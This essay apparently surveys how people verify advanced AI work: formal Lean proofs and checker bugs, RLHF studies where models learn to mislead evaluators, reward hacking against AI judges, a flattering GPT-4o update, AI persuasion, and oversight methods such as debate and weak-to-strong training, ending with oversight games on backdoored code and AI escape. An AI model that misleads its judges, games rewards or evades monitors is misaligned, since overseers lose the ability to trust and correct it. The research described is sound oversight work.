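The machines checked 17 million lines, leaving about twenty that people had to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these clause by clause. Mathlib's statement is that, apart from 1 and the negative even numbers, any complex number at which the zeta function is zero has a real part of ½.

The zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the statement would be false without the exception for negative even numbers. The function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary value there, about −0.977. An early version of the formal statement had no exception for 1. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the arbitrary value had happened to be 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

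David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who worked on this part of Mathlib, published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). That was more than a year before anyone had a proof of it, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The release also included theorems about a family of related functions, but the statements of those theorems came from the release itself and had received less scrutiny.

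Mistakes in formal statements are easy to make. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A more dangerous mistake is to write a statement that covers only cases that can't occur, because its proof is trivial and every proof checker will accept it.

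Some statements take far more than twenty lines to check. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it, and the meaning of the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases in the list. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail somewhere, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis.

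### What Buzzard found in OpenAI's papers

Buzzard was mainly writing about a different set of results, the 722 AI-generated mathematics papers that OpenAI had released in October 2026. About 45% of them came with some Lean code. Three had since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those had Lean code.

The three retractions are weak evidence that the Lean code kept the other papers safe. If retractions had fallen on papers at random, there would have been about a one in six chance that all three landed among the 55% without code. The way the checking works is a better reason to trust the Lean papers.

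Buzzard also found that in around 38 cases, roughly one in eight of the papers with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. He gives the total with Lean code as 290, though 45% of 722 would be about 325. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI did not claim that the code always covered the main theorem. It described the code as going with the papers, which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that Lean had checked the main results.

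Even when the code proves the main theorem, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 and a faulty proof of it, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. The chatbot's Lean proof used the correct factors, so Lean accepted it even though the written proof was still wrong.

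Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives where the closest Lean theorem uses five, so the Lean version is weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They warn only that people who use the paper's intermediate steps are relying on something Lean didn't check.

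### Who checks the checkers?

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. In Lean, a small component called the kernel makes the final check of whether a proof is valid, so a bug there could let a false theorem through. For years, people found very few such bugs. Then in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and people discovered several in a short time, in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers.

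Some users began to worry that an AI meant to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and recommends running the comparison program on them as well as the usual checks.

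One defence is to use several proof checkers written by different people in different programming languages. A false proof would then have to get past all of them. If two checkers each missed one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a million would get past both. But programmers often make the same mistakes, especially when working from the same description of the rules, so the real protection is smaller.

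A stronger defence is to prove that a checker works. Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself, but not in the software that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a separate tool to prove that the translation follows the same procedure. A bug would have to exist in two unrelated sets of software to affect both versions.

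This is somewhat circular, because Claude helped write the Riemann proof and also wrote the checker that approved it, and Lean's ordinary kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would survive only if the ordinary kernel were wrong about con-leche and the independent checkers were also wrong about the Riemann proof. It is hard to see how that could happen by accident. A deliberate attack is harder to rule out in general, but the checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not reach them.

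### Is checking always easier?

After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that its methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, AI will improve fastest at tasks where people can check its work. That leaves open how many important tasks people can check.

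John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people overestimate how many problems have solutions that are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he points out that the belief in easy checking comes from thinking about problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to check. Those problems therefore can't show that checking is easy in general.

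He also gives an example of the opposite, where checking an answer is harder than producing one. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do. But no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

That example refutes the general rule, but it is less worrying than it looks because nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A buyer can reject any program that doesn't come with a proof that it stops. Whoever wrote the program will often know why it stops and can write the reason down. People dealing with a more capable intelligence could likewise accept only work that comes in a form they can check. They would lose some good work, but they would accept far less bad work.

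Machine-checked proofs already help in ordinary software. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, by feeding them randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, has a core with a machine-checked proof that it translates correctly, and the errors they found in CompCert were outside the part that the proof covered.

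The policy works for compilers because they have a clear specification, which is an exact statement of what a program or proof is supposed to achieve. The translated program has to do what the original does. But nobody knows how to write a specification for many of the things people most want from a more capable intelligence.

### Good advice and safe plans

Suppose someone asks an AI whether to leave a secure job and start a business. To check mechanically that its answer is good advice, they would need a definition of "good advice". A sensible gamble may fail, so the definition can't depend only on whether the business succeeds. Good advice might be whatever gives the best chance of a good life, but people disagree about how to weigh income against free time, or their own interests against their family's. The advice may also change what they want. Someone who becomes a workaholic may be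 grateful for the advice ten years later, and it isn't obvious whether their earlier or later preferences should count.

They also can't check the result the way the hip patient could. Even if the business does well, they will never find out how the other choice would have gone. Wentworth makes a similar point about portable air conditioners. Models with a single hose blow indoor air out of the window, which draws warm air into the home from outside. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it good reviews, although the rest of the home benefits less. Others dispute how much this matters in practice, but most buyers couldn't tell it was happening even with the machine in front of them.

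"A safe plan" is nearly as vague. Requiring that a plan can't hurt anyone is too strict, because it would rule out ambulances, which can cause accidents. A limit on the chance of serious harm is more realistic, but someone has to decide which harms are serious, who and how many years to consider, and how small the chance should be. People who agree that safety matters may give different answers.

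Even if they settled on fewer than one expected death in a million uses, a machine could only check the plan against a model of the world, meaning a set of equations and assumptions about how people, machines and diseases behave. If the model leaves out a drug interaction, a patient can die even though the proof is flawless. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't have this problem because it is about numbers, and their definitions settle everything about them that matters.

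People who can't judge a result directly can check something measurable instead, such as whether users rate the advice highly or whether the plan passes a list of safety tests. This often works when the person or system producing the answers isn't trying very hard to pass. It works less well with a very capable one, which can search through far more possibilities and is more likely to find something that passes the tests without being good. Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem with maximum productivity, which was easy to measure but wasn't what the owner wanted.

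People can still specify parts of what they want. They may not be able to define a safe treatment, but they can require that the dose never exceed a certain limit, and a program can check that for every case. They can also ask for flaws, which are easier to verify than safety. If someone names five factors that together make a drug dangerous, a reviewer can test that combination without examining all the others. But if nobody reports a flaw, the reviewer still doesn't know whether one exists. For now, people then have to judge whether the treatment is good enough.

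## How well do people judge work beyond their own ability?

A doctor deciding whether a treatment proposed by an AI is good enough may not be able to see what is wrong with it. She then has to rely on proxies, visible features that usually accompany good work, such as fluent writing, a confident tone or length. AI critics may help her, but a person still has to make the final decision, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes that person as fast becoming the weak link.

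Proxies such as fluency work fairly well between people. Someone who writes three fluent pages about kidney disease has probably studied it, because writing them would be hard otherwise. A language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, so its fluency is much weaker evidence, but people still rely on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers overseeing coding agents assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

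### How approval can rise without accuracy

Relying on proxies does more damage when a judge's verdicts also decide which answers are kept. In a made-up example, a model answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and the judge misses 10 of the mistakes. The developers then train the model to win the judge's approval.

| | Right | Wrong, and the judge notices | Wrong, and the judge misses it | Approved |
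|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| After, if the model gets better at the task | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| After, if the model gets better at looking right | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

The judge sees approval rise from 70 to 100 whether the model gives more right answers or only presents its answers better, and can't tell which has happened. Which one happens depends on what is easier for the model to learn. Giving the right answer may be the simplest way to win approval when a question is within the model's ability, but when the question is too hard for it, only the presentation can improve.

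Even without any training involved, a manager who picks the most convincing of twenty proposals is also selecting for whatever convinces her, which will include polish.

### How does a zipper work?

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people often don't notice when they understand something poorly. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, they rated their understanding lower.

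Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated how well they understood mechanisms, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. For example, they mistake knowing how to use a zipper for knowing how its parts work together. Similarly, a reviewer who learns what an AI-designed drug treats and how to give it could wrongly feel that she understands how it works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises the worry that AI will strengthen this illusion, because people may count information they can easily look up as their own knowledge.

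The academics in Halford's experiment did notice when the graphs became too hard for them. They had to work out an answer, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their first ratings before explaining anything. If that accounts for the difference, reviewers should try to explain a piece of work before they approve it. This takes little effort, but it exposes only gaps that the reviewer can recognise. Rozenblit and Keil could also show their participants an expert's explanation of each device, but there may be no human expert who can explain the work of a far more capable intelligence.

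### Three minutes to judge an answer

Chatbot developers have long used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot.

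The study used two tasks. In one, a small language model was given a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question about it with two possible answers, and it chose one and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

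| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely got better at either task. In the first of the three set-ups, the evaluators' overall error rate rose to 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from guessing. The evaluators still made an effort, using their full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs than before.

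After training, the model's wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote. The training reward had depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

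Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious problems with the experiment. They checked its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the reward model was never given the story. The model in training was given only the beginning, which in about 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, and its reward didn't depend on the facts of the story.

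Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the judge and the model in training, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. This would be expected if a better-informed judge rewards better answers, but the model in training had also gained the story, so the test doesn't isolate the judge's effect. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. In the original set-up it had fallen, so that result depended on more than the missing text.

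Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that training software commonly cuts off long texts and that real people with little time can't check a long article either. The second point is a fair reason to study such judges. But their original paper presented the training as standard without mentioning these choices, so it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

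The evidence about the evaluators holds up better. People who had the story in front of them approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers that the model argued for persuasively, however it came to do so. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study or the programming experiment, though they found shortened inputs in the programming code too.

They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another experiment in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating above 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased the frequency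 of empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were mainly short of time. Other people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answers to the story questions, and the evaluators could probably have done the same. A far more capable system would produce work that its judges couldn't assess even in a year. They might miss even more of its mistakes, but it might also make fewer, and we can't tell which effect would be larger from an experiment with a small model and a three-minute limit.

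### More claims, true or false

An AI may argue for its work while people are judging it, and AI is now more persuasive than expert humans, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran almost 19,000 conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite debaters who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In a separate test, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

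Most of AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to a debater's message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Persuasiveness didn't track accuracy. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. False claims correlated with persuasiveness about as strongly as true ones did. Listeners hardly noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders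 and others were far less accurate, so these results don't show that persuasive AI is usually wrong.

The participants were members of the public in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody had asked them to check anything, and policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show how often AI would persuade an expert to approve a faulty design. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. That is somewhat reassuring for decisions that can wait, but many approvals have to be made sooner.

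Given the speed limit, an easy precaution is to make the system argue briefly and slowly. This would probably reduce the pressure on a judge, but it would also give her fewer true claims to go on.

### How much do experts agree about human work?

How well experts judge each other's work is a baseline for deciding whether AI is to blame for bad judgements. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS secretly sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results for 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35%, so the real committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

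One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less on which papers to highlight. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Part of this disagreement is taste, since highlighted papers should also interest a broad audience. Still, so little overlap weakens the case that experts can recognise exceptional work.

Authors didn't judge their own work well either. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

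Reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers why two committees had disagreed about a paper, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. Only 7% were that the other committee had been right. But in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Some authors also put more effort into answering the friendlier committee, which may have distorted the figures a little.

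The noise doesn't seem limited to one year or one conference. The same experiment at NeurIPS in 2014 gave 25.9%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews for another conference, ICLR, by simulating pairs of committees, and its 2021 result matches the NeurIPS figure.

People in the experiment were judging work by their peers, with hardly any capability gap. A larger gap could easily reduce agreement, but it could also increase it if the work were so good that everyone recognized its quality. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

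### When the answer key was wrong

Physicists recently had to judge work that was more accurate than their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, with answers, from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. No model solved the remaining problem, whose solution involved some play on the wording of the question.

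The score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

This is roughly what should happen once a system becomes more accurate than its judges. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an expert solves 90% of problems correctly and an AI solves 98%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 problems, the AI will be right and the expert wrong about 98 times, and the reverse will happen about 18 times. An expert who blames the AI for every disagreement will be wrong about five times out of six. The humble response is to recheck one's own work, not to defer automatically. The physicists accepted Astra's answers only after finding their own mistakes.

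Other physics tests have had similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* that expert re-grading of leading benchmarks showed the evaluations were broken and the models were already close to the top score.

Rechecking disagreements would miss any mistake that an expert and Astra both made, because their answers would match. This could have happened, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

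Someone who checks only the answer can also miss bad reasoning. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on quantum field theory. The best scored above 95%, but the paper found that models could reach a correct answer through reasoning that didn't support it. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, which are a proxy for sound physics, though a much better one than fluency.

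As a system improves, its remaining mistakes get harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare faults, and argues that highly accurate output can therefore be harder to verify. For example, a reviewer checking Astra's 50 solutions without an answer key would have been looking for a single wrong answer.

### Two rejected papers

Experts found judging much easier in another study of AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

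One agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The other, David Africa, thought the choice of experiments was bizarre, and both found the writing very hard to follow. But they were impressed by the literature reviews and thought that the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

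The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Even so, the verdicts look right, because drawing a sweeping conclusion from a handful of failed attempts is a mistake whoever makes it, and AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

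Africa and Nguyen could see what was wrong without proxies because they had worked on their questions for months and the agents' papers fell well short of what the two could do themselves. The physicists were also experts on their own problems, but Astra made fewer mistakes than they did, so their first verdicts were unreliable where they disagreed with Astra. They corrected those verdicts because a disagreement over a number narrowed down where to look, and because they could follow a calculation once they knew it contained a mistake.

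Experts seem to judge work well when it is below their own level, or when something points them to a specific step they can redo. Neither condition is likely to hold when the capability gap is much larger. For example, a physicist can redo a calculation that takes a day, but not one that would take a human team thirty years.

It is less clear how well people would judge open-ended research, where there is no number to disagree about. Both of the agents' papers were bad, so the reviewers never had to recognise a good one, and a reviewer who rejected every paper would have been right about both. If an agent had found a better approach than the reviewers' own, it might also have looked bizarre to them at first.

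## Does assistance from AI make human judgement reliable?

A reviewer who can't tell whether an AI's research is any good might ask another AI for help. The second system could point out mistakes, argue against the first one, or divide the work into pieces small enough for her to judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. The aim is to keep human judgement of AI reliable as AI becomes more capable.

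Testing whether the methods work is hard because somebody has to know the right answers. Researchers usually handle this with "sandwiching", in which they pick a task that experts can judge but ordinary people can't, give the ordinary people an AI assistant, and see whether their verdicts match the experts'. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried this with exam questions and questions about long stories. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did better than the model alone and better than people without help. The result was encouraging, but the model was far weaker than today's, so people had more to add.

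### What a critic adds

The simplest assistant is an AI critic, which reads a piece of work and lists possible mistakes. A person can often confirm a specific mistake that they would never have found alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes how AI critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics also report problems that don't exist. The paper cites evidence that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether critics will keep up.

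Elasky and his co-authors ran their own experiment with weaker AI models in place of human judges. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model ruled on whether it was correct. In three of the five pairs of models they tried, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it approved fewer wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

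In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less once it had a critique to read, and often just summarised the critic's objection. Either problem might explain the failure, and five pairs are too few to separate them. Either way, a human reviewer should treat a critique as a claim to check. She probably doesn't need a long exchange, since a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

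### Alice, Bob and the judge

Debate also gives the critic a reason to find mistakes. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and the developers train both systems to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

For some questions, truth has a provable advantage. Suppose an AI called Alice claims that exactly 1,000 combinations of 60 yes-or-no variables break a safety rule, and a rival called Bob disagrees. The judge can't test all billion billion combinations, so she asks Alice to split her count by the first variable. Alice answers that the first variable is "no" in 600 of the combinations and "yes" in 400. The judge checks that these add up to 1,000.

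If Alice's total is false, at least one of the two parts is false too. Bob picks a false part, and Alice has to split it by the second variable. After 60 rounds, her claim is about a single combination, which the judge can test herself and find to be false. If Alice's total is true, she can give true numbers in every round, and Bob loses whichever parts he picks. The judge does 60 additions and one test. She relies on Alice's rival in place of the random numbers and algebra that the interactive proof of such a count needed.

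Irving and his co-authors proved more generally that a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can decide every problem in PSPACE by judging a debate of reasonable length, provided that both sides play as well as possible. Interactive proofs cover the same class. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of items the judge has to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of items.

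But Alice and Bob may not have enough computing power to play optimally. A dishonest debater could then argue for a false conclusion in hundreds of plausible steps. Her opponent might know that the conclusion was false but be unable to find the faulty step. Researchers call this kind of argument "obfuscated".

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that the honest side can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. Later work dealt with obfuscated arguments more directly, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. But these guarantees cover only sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where small errors about the parts can't overturn the overall answer.

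The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last small question right. If people are predictably biased about it, a dishonest debater can steer towards the bias. And the debaters have to be real opponents, since two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. It is also unclear how to split a question like "Is this good advice?" so that a false answer must have a false part.

### Debates in front of people

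Experiments with human judges give debate some support, but the judges still make many mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

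Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group that questioned a single AI arguing for one answer, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The percentages fit a group of 92 people with 53 right after the debate, a result that a group that size could get by guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the comparison group, so it had more room to improve.

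When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Confidence was somewhat informative, since judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. But these were only 28% of the judgements, so somebody would still have to decide the rest.

An earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims had similar results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3%. People reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, but AI judges imitating people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

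How much AI debate helps a judge depends a good deal on whether the debaters know something the judge doesn't. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues let AI debaters read a story that the judges couldn't see. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%. The debaters could quote from the story, so some of this benefit came from passing on information. Later in 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judges answer on their own. Overseeing a more capable intelligence is often like this second case, because the judge may have all the documents and still not understand them.

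Debate also had mixed effects on AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

None of these experiments used debaters that had been trained against their judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When they added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong, accuracy stayed close to its peak, which was also slightly higher (74.7% instead of 72.6%).

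The critic also nearly ruined the experiment. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but prevented the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Human judges may need similar protection, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people largely through the number of claims it made.

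### Dividing the work

If a task is too big to judge, an AI can divide it into parts that a person can judge separately. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books this way. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, so someone checking one step didn't need to read the whole book. In iterated amplification, an earlier proposal, developers train a model to imitate a person who divides a task among several AI helpers, then give the person copies of the new model as helpers and train again.

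In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and had the model split each one into subtasks. People answered the subtasks that the model was unsure about, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching, but it didn't rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception.

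Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about, and that no one had the task of judging whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. This is a serious problem for oversight because an AI could change a supplier's bank details, approve an invoice and archive the old records, and each step might look fine to the person checking it. Only someone who looked at all three steps together would see the fraud.

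### A weak teacher

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the judge will make mistakes, and relies on the more capable model to learn the right thing anyway. Researchers test it by letting a small AI model play the part of the human overseer:

1. They train the small model on a task, and it labels new examples, getting some of them wrong.
2. They train a more capable model on those labels.
3. They compare the result with what the more capable model can do when it learns from correct labels.

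The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the teacher's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed far better than its teacher and nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

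A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot. Someone fluent in French who studies a badly spelled list of verbs will probably work out what the list is for and not copy every mistake. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that something like this happens in a simplified neural network, where training a strong model on a weak model's output draws out knowledge the strong model already has.

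This is a reason for hope when the teacher's mistakes are scattered. If the teacher always makes the same mistake, the student may learn it as part of the task. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that the strong model can become confidently wrong exactly where the weak model has blind spots. For example, if reviewers always approve well-written medical advice, a model may learn that good medical advice means well-written advice.

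AI agents have made rapid progress on the test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a scorer that knew the right answers, and people overseeing a superintelligence would have no such scorer. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a full-scale commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

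### Overseers in a chain

People might oversee the most capable system indirectly, by overseeing a modest AI that oversees a slightly more capable one, and so on up. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well this might work in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight, fitted curves to the results, and calculated the best number of oversight steps. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when the other system is 400 Elo points stronger. In chess, the weaker player would win about one game in eleven at that gap.

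| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest partly because a judge who tossed a coin would win half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The estimated success rates fall further as the capability gap grows.

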